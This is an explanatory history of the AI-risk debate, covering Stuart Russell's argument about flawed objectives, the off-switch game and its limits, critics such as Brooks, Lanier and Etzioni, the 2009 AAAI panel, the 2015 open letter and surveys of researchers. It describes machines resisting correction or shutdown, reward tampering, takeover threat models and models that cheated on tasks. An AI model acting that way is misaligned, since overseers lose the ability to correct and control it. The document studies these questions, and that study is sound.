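The question came from David Lodge's novel *Small World*, in which the hero upsets a panel of literary theorists by asking what would happen if they were right. The theorists seem not to have thought about it, and Russell and Norvig suspected that AI researchers hadn't either. Russell's undated slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, include part of their discussion. Russell and Norvig noted that nobody had yet recommended reducing the planet to a cinder. But Fredkin and Moravec had suggested that humanity's survival might matter less once it had created a higher intelligence, which Russell and Norvig called "something to think about."

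In the late 1990s, Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture", which left him with the impression that most AI researchers had no interest in the long-term effects of their work. He recalled this in *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), a set of notes by the charity evaluator GiveWell.

The textbook's third edition, published at the end of 2009, covered the risks at more length. In one example, a machine told to minimize human suffering might eliminate humans as the surest way to do it. The post *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook* quotes another example, which Russell and Norvig credited to Minsky: a program built to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem, might take over the Earth's resources to build bigger computers. They concluded that even a chess program needs safeguards if it can learn and alter itself.

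Russell raised the subject with his colleagues in August 2013, when he organized a panel in Beijing at one of the field's main conferences. In his slides, he called success in AI the biggest event in human history and added that it might be the last. The panelists included Henry Kautz, a former president of the AAAI, and Sebastian Thrun, who had developed Google's driverless car. Russell asked them what the field should do, but did not yet offer a proposal of his own.

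Six months later he explained to GiveWell why so few colleagues worked on the problem. They associated it with science fiction, had nearer problems to solve, and sometimes took warnings as attacks by people who feared technology. He thought the main obstacle was the lack of a technical framework for studying it, which had probably held back Wiener's generation too. He suggested bringing about a dozen researchers together for a week or two, and expected them to need a few more years to publish a framework and get some useful results. *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes him as saying that senior people who had never expressed concern in public now privately thought the field should take the issue very seriously.

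Most of the public first heard of Russell's concern in the spring of 2014, through an article he wrote with Stephen Hawking and two MIT physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. In The Independent's version, they used the release of *Transcendence*, a film about a superhuman computer, to argue that dismissing such machines as science fiction might be humanity's worst mistake ever. They wrote that if a superior alien civilization announced it would arrive in a few decades, people would not just reply, "OK, call us when you get here". Yet according to the article, little serious research on AI's risks was being done outside four small non-profit institutes. The article said AI's long-term impact depends on whether anyone can control it at all, but didn't explain why control might fail.

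### The argument of 2014

Russell gave the explanation in his slides and in short essays that year. It has four steps:

1. An AI system chooses the actions that it expects to achieve its objective best, and people supply the objective.
2. People can't write down everything they value, so the objective will probably leave something out.
3. Whatever its objective is, a capable machine will tend to have Omohundro's basic drives, so it will protect itself and its objective and gather resources.
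4. A capable machine with a flawed objective will therefore pursue it against people's interests, and will have reasons to stop them from correcting it.

Russell's argument, like Omohundro's, doesn't require malice. It doesn't require an army of robots either, because Russell thought an internet connection would be more than enough for an AI to influence the world with words, as people do.

Russell gave a mathematical reason why a small omission could be enough for the second step. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) wrote that when a system controls several variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often set the others "to extreme values".

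Suppose a machine divides 100 units of water between a farm, which gets x, and a village, which gets y. Its objective is the size of the harvest, 10√x tonnes, so the best plan is x = 100 and y = 0. The last 19 units raise the harvest only from 90 tonnes to 100, but the machine still gives them to the farm because its objective places no value on the village's water. If its designers had valued that water by the same formula, the objective would have been 10√x + 10√y. The best plan would then have given each side 50 units, for a total of about 141, compared with 100 when the farm gets everything.

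Russell was right to write "often" and not "always". The village loses its water because the village and the farm compete for the same supply. If y were the colour of the barn, the machine would have no reason to change it. A rule that the village must get at least 30 units would fix this example, but designers would have to think of a rule like this for everything people care about, and a more capable machine can affect more of those things.

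### Fusion and moonshine

Russell often compared AI safety with containment in nuclear fusion. "It isn't 'Ethics of AI', it's common sense!" he wrote in his slides. Fusion researchers have to contain a gas far hotter than the Sun's surface, and they regard this as one of the main problems of their field, not as a matter for ethicists. Russell expected control to become just as central to AI.

The comparison with fusion containment is a good answer to anyone who thinks safety is somebody else's job, but it makes the incentives look better than they are. If the gas in a fusion reactor escapes its magnetic field, it cools and the reaction stops, so a reactor without containment produces no power and nobody can sell one. An AI system with a flawed objective may work well enough to sell for years. A fission plant is a closer match, since it can make money until it melts down. Russell's *Many Experts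 Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019) uses accidents such as Chernobyl to make a different point, that neglecting the risks can destroy the benefits too.

Russell did think that commercial incentives would help. He expected that self-driving cars and household robots would need to understand a good deal about human values before anyone would trust them, so companies would have to work on the problem early. He was partly right. Companies have spent heavily on making their chatbots helpful and inoffensive, but customers reward them mainly for fixing visible faults.

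Russell's other favourite comparison was with atomic energy. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell told this story to answer people who, like Rodney Brooks, thought there was nothing to worry about for centuries.

The story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but it is only one case. Experts also err in the other direction, as Herbert Simon did with his forecast for 1985. Szilard also had only an idea in 1933. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in late 1938, and the first reactor ran in 1942, nine years after Rutherford's remark. That is still a short time to prepare for a dangerous technology, which was Russell's main point. He later asked whether people who discovered that an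 asteroid would hit the Earth in 2069 would wait until 2068 to start work. But astronomers would know what the asteroid was going to do, whereas researchers who start early on AI may prepare for the wrong kind of machine.

### Machines that don't know what people want

Wiener had told people in 1960 to be sure of the purpose they put into a machine. Russell argued that they never could be, so the field should stop building machines whose safety depended on that certainty. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) called the usual approach the "standard model", in which people specify a fixed objective and the machine optimizes it. He noted that economists, statisticians and control engineers work the same way. He said the approach suits a game like Go, where the rules define winning, but is a mistake for machines operating in the real world.

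Russell wanted a machine's objective to be whatever people actually prefer, with the machine starting out uncertain what that is. It would learn from their choices, requests and commands, and from what they leave undone. This turned a general warning into a research programme, because AI researchers had spent decades on methods for handling uncertainty about the state of the world but had nearly always assumed that the machine knew its objective perfectly.

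Part of the method already existed. In a 1998 conference paper, Russell proposed running reinforcement learning backwards. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with behaviour and works out what reward would explain it. He was interested in explaining how animals and people behave, not in safety. In 2000 he and Andrew Ng, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, published some of the first algorithms and described a basic difficulty. If every outcome is worth zero, all behaviour is equally good, so a reward of zero everywhere "explains" anything anyone does. An algorithm needs further assumptions to choose a sensible explanation. (Ng later became a prominent sceptic about AI risk, and compared it to overpopulation on Mars.)

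By 2014 Russell was proposing the method as a way to align machines with human values. A household robot that watches its owner make coffee every morning should learn that she values coffee in the morning, without starting to want coffee for itself.

In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell turned this into a game between a person and a robot, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Both players get the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. Because the person knows the robot is learning, she can teach it. Suppose a gardener wants a robot to pull up weeds but leave the wild poppies. If she were only trying to get the weeding done, she would start with the nearest bed, which has no poppies, and the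 robot would learn nothing about them. To teach the robot, she can start with a bed where weeds and poppies grow together, so it sees her leave the poppies.

The approach also offers an answer to reward tampering. Russell (2017) argued in conference slides that the usual mathematics of reinforcement learning wrongly treats the reward signal as the reward itself. He treated the signal as a human action that gives the robot information about the true reward. On this view, a robot that hijacks the signal gains nothing and loses that information. Daniel Dewey had made a similar proposal in 2011. Russell also set a goal for the whole programme, a "desired theorem" proving that people are better off with the robot than without it.

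The Future of Life Institute reported that in 2016 Russell received more than $5.5 million from the Open Philanthropy Project for a new research centre at Berkeley. In the same article, he described the sort of machine he had in mind. If King Midas asked it to turn everything he touched to gold, it would ask whether he meant his food, drink and relatives too.

### When a robot should accept the off switch

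The best-known result of the programme concerns the switch that Omohundro's chess robot would disable. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell imagined a robot that is considering an action worth U to its owner, where U may be positive or negative and the robot doesn't know which. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let her switch it off if she objects. If she knows what she wants, she will stop it exactly when U is below zero. Waiting is therefore at least as good as either alternative:

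E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

Suppose the robot is about to throw out a pile of old papers. It estimates a 70% chance that its owner would be glad, which is worth 10 points, and a 30% chance that the pile contains something she needs, which would lose 20 points. If it acts at once, its expected score is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point. If it switches itself off, it scores nothing. If it lets her decide, she will switch it off when the pile contains something she needs, so its expected score is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 points. The robot leaves the off switch alone because it would learn from her decision to use it that the papers should be kept.

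The robot's uncertainty helps only if it can learn more. As Russell acknowledged, a machine that will never get more evidence can average over the possible objectives and treat the average as fixed. In the example, a robot that could not consult its owner would throw out the papers, because the expected gain from doing so is one point.

The robot's incentive to wait also shrinks as it becomes more confident, and it can disappear if the owner makes mistakes. Suppose she gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. At 70% confidence, the robot expects 4.4 points from asking her, so it asks. At 97% confidence, it expects 9.1 points from acting without asking but only about 7.6 from asking, so it acts. That is sensible if the robot's confidence is justified. But a robot that has watched its owner for years will be confident about most things, and Yudkowsky objected that such a machine would no longer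 have a reason to accept correction.

A robot can also be confident and wrong. If its designers gave zero probability to the owner's wanting old papers, nothing she said could raise that probability, because updating on evidence multiplies the starting probability, and zero times anything is zero. Ryan Carey showed in 2018 that such mistakes in a robot's initial beliefs can make it ignore an order to shut down. In 2024 Russell and several colleagues found that a robot that has seen something its owner hasn't may do better to avoid the off switch, even if she never makes a mistake, because she would be deciding without that information.

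The result is still useful despite these limits. Before 2016, many people thought any machine that maximized expected utility would resist being switched off. The inequality shows that whether it resists depends on what it believes about its objective. It doesn't show how to give a real machine the right beliefs, or how to make sure it cares about its owner's preferences.

### Brooks and Lanier

Brooks published his Robohub essay calling AI a tool in November 2014, the same week as Lanier's attack on AI mythology. He argued that a malevolent machine would need intentions of its own, which does not answer Russell's argument, since that requires only a badly chosen objective. His doubts about how fast AI would progress were more relevant. He pointed out that people had built winged aircraft for over a century before engineers at MIT got one to land on a branch like a bird. They succeeded mostly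 because they had worked out the mathematics of stalling, not because of faster computers. He thought that with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentions of a lizard in 30 years.

Brooks was right that faster computers alone had not enabled aircraft to perch, but they improved AI's use of language far more than he expected. AI systems now hold conversations and carry out long tasks, and researchers did not have to reproduce a lizard's mind first.

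Brooks later raised a better objection, arguing that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal people had given it would have to understand the problems it was causing them. Russell replied that the machine might understand those problems but would have no reason to avoid them unless that was part of its objective. Russell's reply is correct for a machine with a fixed objective. But language models have made Brooks's point look stronger, because they learn from human writing and can usually explain why people would object to a harmful plan. This makes it easier to tell a machine what people want, though some models have still cheated on tasks against their instructions.

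In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) focused less on whether machines would become dangerous than on what people believed about them. He compared the expectation of superintelligence to a religion in which an all-powerful being is about to arrive, and argued that this story benefited the people who owned the computers. Automatic translation, for example, needed new examples every day from millions of human translators, but companies could present the result as the work of an artificial mind and avoid paying the translators.

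Lanier also suggested a thought experiment in which somebody invents a cheap, deadly drone that anyone can print at home. It would make no difference to the victims whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI system sent it. He concluded that the danger lies in the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world, and that worrying about the algorithm is a distraction.

Lanier's argument is sound for drones, which a government should restrict whoever flies them. It works less well for a machine that can look for other means when one is blocked, such as persuading or paying people, and society can't restrict every means that people use. In *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014), MIRI complained that some people discussing Lanier's essay had probably not had time to read Nick Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence*, which had prompted much of the discussion.

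Lanier identified a problem that Russell later took up. He argued that nobody could tell whether a recommendation system was measuring people's tastes or shaping them, because most of its data came from people it had already influenced. By 2019 Russell was using social media as a leading example of a wrong objective, since software that maximizes clicks can learn to change what people want. The same problem threatens Russell's own solution, because a robot that learns its owner's preferences by watching her may also change them. Armstrong had found a similar fault in agents that learn their values.

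### Norvig and Etzioni

Russell had not convinced his co-author Norvig. In an essay excerpted in MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015), he wrote that Good's argument "fetishizes" intelligence as a single superpower. Norvig had recently spent an hour reading and thinking about the Middle East without finding a solution, and he doubted that a mind a thousand times faster would have found one. He added that some computing problems are too large for any amount of cleverness to solve.

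Even if all this is true, people could still be in danger, since a machine doesn't have to solve every problem to outwit them. Russell answered a similar argument by Kevin Kelly, who thought that "smarter than humans" had no clear meaning because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell wrote that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, but that this does them little good when their survival depends on what people decide.

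Oren Etzioni challenged the worry in September 2016 by surveying fellows of the AAAI about when superintelligence would arrive. About two thirds chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni described this as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that experts did not consider AI a threat to humanity. Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Russell had himself chosen "more than 25 years" in the survey. He and Dafoe pointed out that Etzioni had not asked the fellows about danger, and that by Etzioni's reasoning people should also ignore the risks of climate change.

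They were clearly right that a forecast of when something will arrive is not an estimate of how dangerous it will be. Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous researcher who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He said both sides wanted to judge the risk from data and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom. He wrote that "time will tell" about the rest.

### From redefining the field to regulating it

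In his 2022 essay, Russell expected researchers to move over the next decade from pure deep learning to systems built from separate parts that used logic and probability. He described the language systems of the time as brittle and often parrot-like. So far the field has gone the other way, which makes his programme harder to carry out. In his model, a robot has explicit probabilities for what people might want, and engineers can't find anything so clear inside a large neural network.

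Developers have adopted only half of Russell's proposal. When they train a language model on human ratings, they often infer a reward from people's choices, as in inverse reinforcement learning. But they then usually train the model to maximize that reward as if it were correct, which is still the standard model, except that the objective is learned.

Russell has openly acknowledged that problems remain. A machine that assumes people always act on their preferences will conclude that someone who loses at chess wanted to lose. People's preferences also conflict and change over time, so a designer has to decide whether a machine should serve a person's preferences in 2022 or in 2035. Even a perfect design would not stop somebody from choosing to build a dangerous one. Russell was "less sanguine" about preventing that, because governments had done so badly against malicious software.

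His view of regulation has changed the most. In 2014 he insisted that he did not want to stop AI research. *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk*, a summary by Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, reports that he dismissed fears that people like him would call for regulation of basic research. He wanted the field to change its own goal instead. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. In October 2025, as *The Professor's Paradox* (2025) notes, he signed another, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely.

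Russell said this was only a demand for adequate safety measures from companies whose own leaders thought their technology might cause human extinction, not a ban in the usual sense. In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, he told the news agency AFP that he believed the heads of the main AI companies wanted to stop racing but that none could do so alone, and he called on governments to step in. He still considered safety part of the engineering, but he no longer seemed to expect engineers to insist on it unless the law required them to.

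## How did the AI profession respond as a body?

The AAAI, the main professional society for AI researchers, was the closest thing they had to a collective voice. In 2008 its president set up a study of AI's long-term future, and the researchers who took part mostly concluded that the public had little to fear. By January 2015 several of them were calling for research on how to make AI systems do what people want, although the profession's leaders still ranked the risk of catastrophe well below nearer-term problems.

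### The study of 2008 and 2009

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the AAAI, chaired the study with Bart Selman of Cornell. In the New York Times article *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), Horvitz said that "sooner or later we would have to make some sort of statement", because a growing number of people were voicing concern about intelligent machines. He thought technologists were replacing religion with ideas that resembled the Rapture. Some of his colleagues were also thinking of Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, which was about to become a film.

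Twenty-five researchers took part, including Sebastian Thrun, Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. David McAllester led a group on the pace of progress, public concerns and control. David Waltz's group covered legal and ethical questions, such as who is liable when an autonomous system does unexpected damage. Milind Tambe's group was to judge the nature and timing of disruptive advances. But in their interim report that August, Horvitz and Selman instead described a group on "shorter-term challenges", and gave no dates for any advance.

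The members worked by e-mail and phone for several months, then met in private on 21 and 22 February 2009 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. In 1975 molecular biologists had met there to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering, after halting some of their own experiments. Horvitz and Selman wanted to show the same sense of responsibility but thought the two cases were otherwise different. The biologists had faced a sudden breakthrough, whereas AI had advanced gradually, at a pace its own researchers called somewhat disappointing.

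According to the New York Times, the members paid particular attention to crime, asking what a criminal could do with a program that imitated a human voice or one that mined personal information from phones. Voice-cloning fraud has since become common. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon said the meeting had changed his thinking, though not about superintelligence. He arrived believing that Kurzweil and Bill Joy were far off in their predictions, and he left wanting to speak out about how much data people's devices and services were collecting.

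### Reassurance before research

The panel was skeptical about an intelligence explosion and a large-scale loss of control, but it still supported more research on complex systems. McAllester's group also suggested telling people outside the field that radical outcomes were unlikely, and explaining "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists in this realm". Yet Horvitz and Selman gave hardly any rationale beyond the field's slow progress. They did not discuss Omohundro's argument from the year before that harmless goals could produce dangerous machines. His argument was about what capable machines would do whenever they arrived, so slow progress does not refute it.

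Some panelists wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better, so that technical work could show how likely one was and what it might lead to. This request was somewhat at odds with the advice to reassure the public. Scientists can reasonably call something unlikely before studying it in detail, but a panel that sees a need for that study should present its confidence as provisional.

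The philosophers Wallach and Allen (2009), in *More on the AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, observed that the panel had included nobody from machine ethics, the field that studies how to make machines behave morally. Bill Hibbard counted the panel among the "calming voices" he attacked in *AI is a Threat Despite Calming Voices* (2010). He accepted that people might keep control of the machines, but pointed out that those people would be the machines' owners, who could use them to put others out of work or keep a dictator in power. This criticism was partly unfair, because the panel had discussed misuse by criminals and hostile governments. Hibbard also worried that the rich would buy themselves larger minds and that the law would then treat everyone else as it treats children. The panel's published topics did not include this concern.

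Horvitz and Selman called their report interim. The final version had still not appeared when an academic book reprinted the interim report in 2012, and the AAAI's web page about the study has only the interim report and some slides.

The press made the panel sound much more worried than it was. The *New York Times* put the story on its front page and opened with computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. It reported only several paragraphs later that the scientists generally discounted the idea of a centralized superintelligence. *Smart machines*, a *New Scientist* story (Campbell, 2009), likewise began with invading machines and smartphone viruses that mimic their victims. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow, who knew several of the panelists and considered them reasonable, wrote in *The Singularity* (2009) that the *Times* article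 read like bad science fiction.

Paul Berg, who had organized the biologists' meeting in 1975, gave Horvitz his best defence. Berg told the New York Times that scientists need to talk to the public before opposition hardens, as it had over genetically modified food. Horvitz gave a similar reason five years later, when he wrote that people's anxieties need an answer "even if they are unwarranted". This is a good reason to hold a study, but it also gives the organizers a motive to find the anxieties unwarranted.

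### From Asilomar to Puerto Rico

Interest inside the field grew over the next few years. The panel that Russell chaired in Beijing in August 2013 was on a Friday afternoon, after the last research talks, and the speakers wondered whether anyone would come. Bryson (2013), in *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, recalled that the hall was completely full, more so than for many of the conference's main lectures. The panelists disagreed about whether humanity ever faces threats to its existence. Bryson replied that "Groups are getting bigger" when one of them objected that past disasters had wiped out only some groups of people.

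Horvitz also wanted something more permanent than a one-year panel, and in 2014 he persuaded Stanford University to host a study that would report every five years for a century. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, listed 18 possible topics, one of which was the loss of control of AI systems. He asked what might lead to this and what people could do in advance to make it less likely. But he expected that delays in putting useful AI to work, for example in hospitals, would continue to do more harm than the dangers some people had raised.

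In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit, held a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, and kept the press out so that people could speak freely. Horvitz, Selman, Russell, Peter Norvig and the three founders of DeepMind helped to organize it. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the programme covered economics, law and the route to human-level AI, and gave one afternoon to the question "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Selman, Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk spoke in that session, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Shane Legg were on the discussion panel. Wendell Wallach, who had complained about the guest list in 2009, also attended.

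Selman told the conference that a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds since Asilomar, when the panel had seen no great urgency. He said this was mainly because machines were finally beginning to see and hear. For decades researchers had written planning and reasoning programs that assumed another system would supply sensory information, and now other systems could. He also admitted that nobody had predicted the success of deep learning, and that many researchers had given up on neural networks before it came.

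This explanation reflects badly on the panel's reasoning in 2009. The panel had taken comfort from slow progress, and five years later progress was no longer slow. Selman did not say that anyone had found a flaw in the arguments about control, or a new argument in their favour. If researchers' concern depends on the latest results, they may start too late on work that takes many years.

Selman said there was still no consensus about what to do. The biologists of 1975 could confine dangerous experiments to secure laboratories and ban a few of them. AI researchers might agree to ban autonomous killer drones, he thought, but they could hardly restrict the underlying methods, because self-driving cars need them too. He preferred to build safeguards into the systems, such as provable limits on behaviour or a separate program that monitors the main one.

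### What the open letter asked for

On 11 January 2015, six days after the conference ended, the organizers published an open letter of a few paragraphs, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. The signatories wrote that AI was progressing steadily, that its benefits could be huge, and that researchers should study how to obtain them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". They recommended more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, explaining that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do."

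The letter does not contain the words "risk", "danger" or "superintelligence", and "control" appears only in "control theory", a branch of engineering. In its boldest claim, the signatories wrote that AI research had so far concentrated on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose", and that studying how to make AI benefit society would significantly expand the field. Russell had been making much the same complaint.

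News coverage gave a misleading impression of the letter. CNET's headline was *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines* (Statt, 2015). BBC News' *Experts pledge to rein in AI research* combined the letter with Stephen Hawking's separate warning a month earlier that AI could end the human race. The BBC's headline was close to the opposite of the truth, since the signatories had asked for more research and had not offered to rein in any. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* called the BBC's version a falsehood and described the letter as "not ominous at all".

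That was true of the letter but less true of the longer document attached to it. AFP's *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* (2015) reported that the letter raised the prospect of losing control of AI systems, which is wrong about the letter and right about the attachment. The AAAI's magazine printed a version of this document later in the year as Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. It divides the technical work under four headings:

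- Verification: did the builders make the system right?
- Validity: did they make the right system?
- Security: can outsiders manipulate it?
- Control: if the builders got it wrong, can they still fix it?

The first two are easy to confuse. A verification proof shows that a system will meet certain requirements if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. Engineers might prove, for example, that a self-driving car will never hit anything as long as its cameras can see 50 metres ahead. The proof doesn't apply in fog that cuts visibility below 50 metres. It also doesn't show that avoiding collisions is a sufficient requirement, since a car that never leaves the garage would meet it.

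For the long term, Russell and colleagues applied the same headings to much more capable machines. On control, they cited Omohundro's argument about self-preservation. They called for work on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist being switched off or given a different task, and on secure containers for systems that might misbehave. They answered the panel's scepticism by comparing this research to home insurance, which people buy although their houses will probably never burn down. They argued that a modest research budget is justified as long as the chance of very capable AI is not negligible.

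"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also presented itself as a natural continuation of the 2009 study, but it quoted the study selectively. Its section on control quoted the panel's "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" and its support for further research. Between the two, an ellipsis replaced the panel's doubts about a large-scale loss of control, which was the subject of the section.

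### What the signatures meant

More than 70 people had signed by the day the letter came out, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They included Thomas Dietterich, then president of the AAAI; Horvitz and Selman; Francesca Rossi, the president of the field's main international conference; and Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, the best-known researchers in deep learning. At least eight of the 25 members of the 2009 panel were among the early signatories. Nearly 7,000 people had signed by the end of the year.

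The list of signatories is impressive, but the letter was worded broadly enough that people who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign it. Omohundro signed, and so did Etzioni, who had just argued against the popular fear of AI. Anyone who wanted safer self-driving cars could agree that AI systems must do what people want. In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015), published that March, Bengio worried that talk of extreme danger might lead "crazy people" to attack researchers. Dileep George, who had spoken in Puerto Rico and signed the letter, said researchers had a duty to teach the public the difference between Hollywood and reality.

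GiveWell couldn't tell how many signatories meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI. In *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (GiveWell, 2015), it reasoned that if they did, the problem deserved to be taken more seriously. If they didn't, they had signed without looking closely at what they were endorsing, which suggested that the people best placed to examine the danger weren't doing so. That would be a reason to discount experts' reassurances, but not evidence that the danger is real.

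A more tangible result of the conference was Musk's gift of $10 million, which the Future of Life Institute was to distribute to researchers, giving work on AI risk a budget that it had never had in Good's generation.

### How the profession's leaders ranked the risks

Dietterich and Horvitz set out their own priorities two weeks after the letter in *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), where they wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged more to science fiction. That October they published a longer version, *Rise of Concerns about AI* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), in the magazine of the main American computing society. They dropped the remark about science fiction and wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating how people might lose control of intelligent machines, even if the danger seemed tiny and remote.

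But they thought it mattered more for researchers to concentrate on five nearer risks: programming errors, cyberattacks, badly worded instructions, confusion when control passes between a person and a machine, and the effects of automation on jobs and wealth. They illustrated the fourth risk with an airline pilot who suddenly takes over from the autopilot without knowing what the plane is doing. Wiener had warned of the same weakness in 1960.

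Dietterich and Horvitz thought an intelligence explosion ran counter to what computer scientists know about computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires. Some problems become so much harder as they grow that even an enormously faster machine can solve only slightly larger ones. This is a sound argument against unlimited improvement, but a weaker one against the possibility of machines that far surpass people, because human researchers face the same limits and still improve their machines. Dietterich and Horvitz allowed that self-improvement might produce "significant jumps in competencies".

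Dietterich and Horvitz accepted part of Russell's argument in their discussion of badly worded instructions. They named this risk after the Sorcerer's Apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water and can't make it stop. In their example, a self-driving car told to get to the airport as quickly as possible should not drive at 125 miles an hour. They wrote that many stories about uncontrollable superintelligence are variations on this problem, and that a machine should work out what people intend, ask when it is unsure and always remain open to feedback. Russell wanted nearly the same thing. But a passenger can still stop the car, and he and Omohundro were worried about a machine capable enough to prevent people from stopping it. Dietterich and Horvitz treated both problems as one risk, which made the harder one look like an extreme case of a problem that engineers were already solving.

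The profession's leaders had therefore changed their views on what to study much more than their views on how serious the risk was. In 2009 the AAAI's panel was sceptical about a loss of control and suggested explaining to outsiders why scientists were comfortable. In 2015 Dietterich and Horvitz still leaned towards thinking the risk small and distant, but they wanted it studied more deeply, and reduced through safety practices if it proved significant. The change made it respectable for a young researcher to work on the problem. It did not commit the AAAI to anything, since its president had signed the letter as an individual. Nor could a few prominent signatures show what most of its members believed.

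## What did most AI researchers think, as far as anyone measured it?

Before 2015, few people asked ordinary AI researchers what they thought about the danger. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of the field, did so in a 1972 poll on the arrival of human-level AI, which included a question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines (Müller and Bostrom, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). About half of those who answered it thought the risk negligible. Most of the others called it substantial, and a few thought it overwhelming.

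The next useful evidence dates from 2011 to 2013, when Alexander Kruel interviewed researchers by e-mail and Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, two philosophers at Oxford, sent out a questionnaire.

### Kruel's interviews

Kruel, who was neither a journalist nor an academic, told the researchers that he was writing for the blog LessWrong. *Kruel AI Interviews*, a summary by AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, counts 37 experts. Twenty of them gave a full set of dates for human-level AI, with medians of 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. Most of the 37 seem to have found it implausible that such AI would cause human extinction.

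The median of 2035 depends heavily on whom Kruel asked. He had no fixed rule for choosing people, and wrote to well-known researchers, people he found by searching for terms like "AIXI", and people LessWrong's readers suggested. Seven interviewees, including Shane Legg, worked on general AI or had written that it would arrive soon, and they put the date of even odds between 2020 and 2032. Nils Nilsson and three others from more conventional parts of the field gave dates of 2050, 2052, about 2110 and 2200. A few more people like Nilsson would have moved the median decades later.

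Kruel's wording also caused trouble. He first asked about "human-level" intelligence, which several researchers called meaningless, so he changed the question to ask about AI as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. He also asked for the probability of extinction given "badly done" AI, meaning AI that could modify itself and that nobody had proved safe. Answering this strictly means assuming that somebody has built such a machine, but many researchers answered as if he had asked whether anyone would.

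### What the sceptics were answering

Many of Kruel's sceptics rejected the idea that machines would turn against people, but did not address Omohundro's argument, which is different. Pat Hayes, who had worked with John McCarthy on the foundations of AI, put the chance of extinction at zero and called the idea ludicrous. He saw no reason why a manufactured system would have any emotional stance towards people or any lust for power, but the chess robot in Omohundro's argument has neither.

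But Hayes also made a more relevant argument. He imagined a superintelligent machine as an unworldly "boffin" that thinks about whatever people ask it and has no wish to change anything. LessWrong's readers objected that a machine whose only goal was to answer a hard question would seek more computers to answer it with, as in Minsky's example of the Riemann hypothesis. Their objection applies to a machine that plans its actions to get the answer, but not to a program that produces a reply and stops, which is closer to what Hayes described.

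William Uther, who knew the working approximations of AIXI well, came closer to Omohundro's claim. He dismissed machines like those in the *Terminator* films, partly because it isn't hard to build an off switch. He thought AI was more likely to cause trouble in the manner of the Sorcerer's Apprentice, but this worried him less because the machine would not be trying to hurt anyone. In that story, though, the broom floods the house without any intent to harm. Monica Anderson, who worked on language understanding, answered the question about control by writing that ten people with pitchforks and ten copies of last year's best AI could always unplug the latest model. Her plan might well work if those people realized in time that they needed to unplug it.

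Others were reassured because they thought nobody was close to building a human-level machine. Hector Levesque, a Canadian specialist in how machines represent knowledge, called the risk low and noted that AI was well behind what people had predicted. Paul Cohen of the University of Arizona put the risk at "near zero". Yet Levesque thought the chances were good that a human-level machine would quickly become superhuman, and Cohen was sure that a machine able to understand what it read would far outdo people within days, weeks or months. Levesque said he would expect human-level AI within five years once a machine could read as well as a ten-year-old. Language models have since passed most tests of that kind, so his reason for thinking the risk was low has largely gone.

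Pei Wang and J. Storrs Hall, who both worked on general AI, attacked the idea of "provably friendly" machines. Wang compared requiring such a proof to asking the Wright brothers to prove that aeroplanes were safe before building one. Hall compared it to demanding proof from a baby's DNA that the baby would never sin. These are good objections to requiring a proof, but they don't show that unproven machines are safe. Wang accepted that AI could lead to human extinction, but said physics, chemistry and biology could too.

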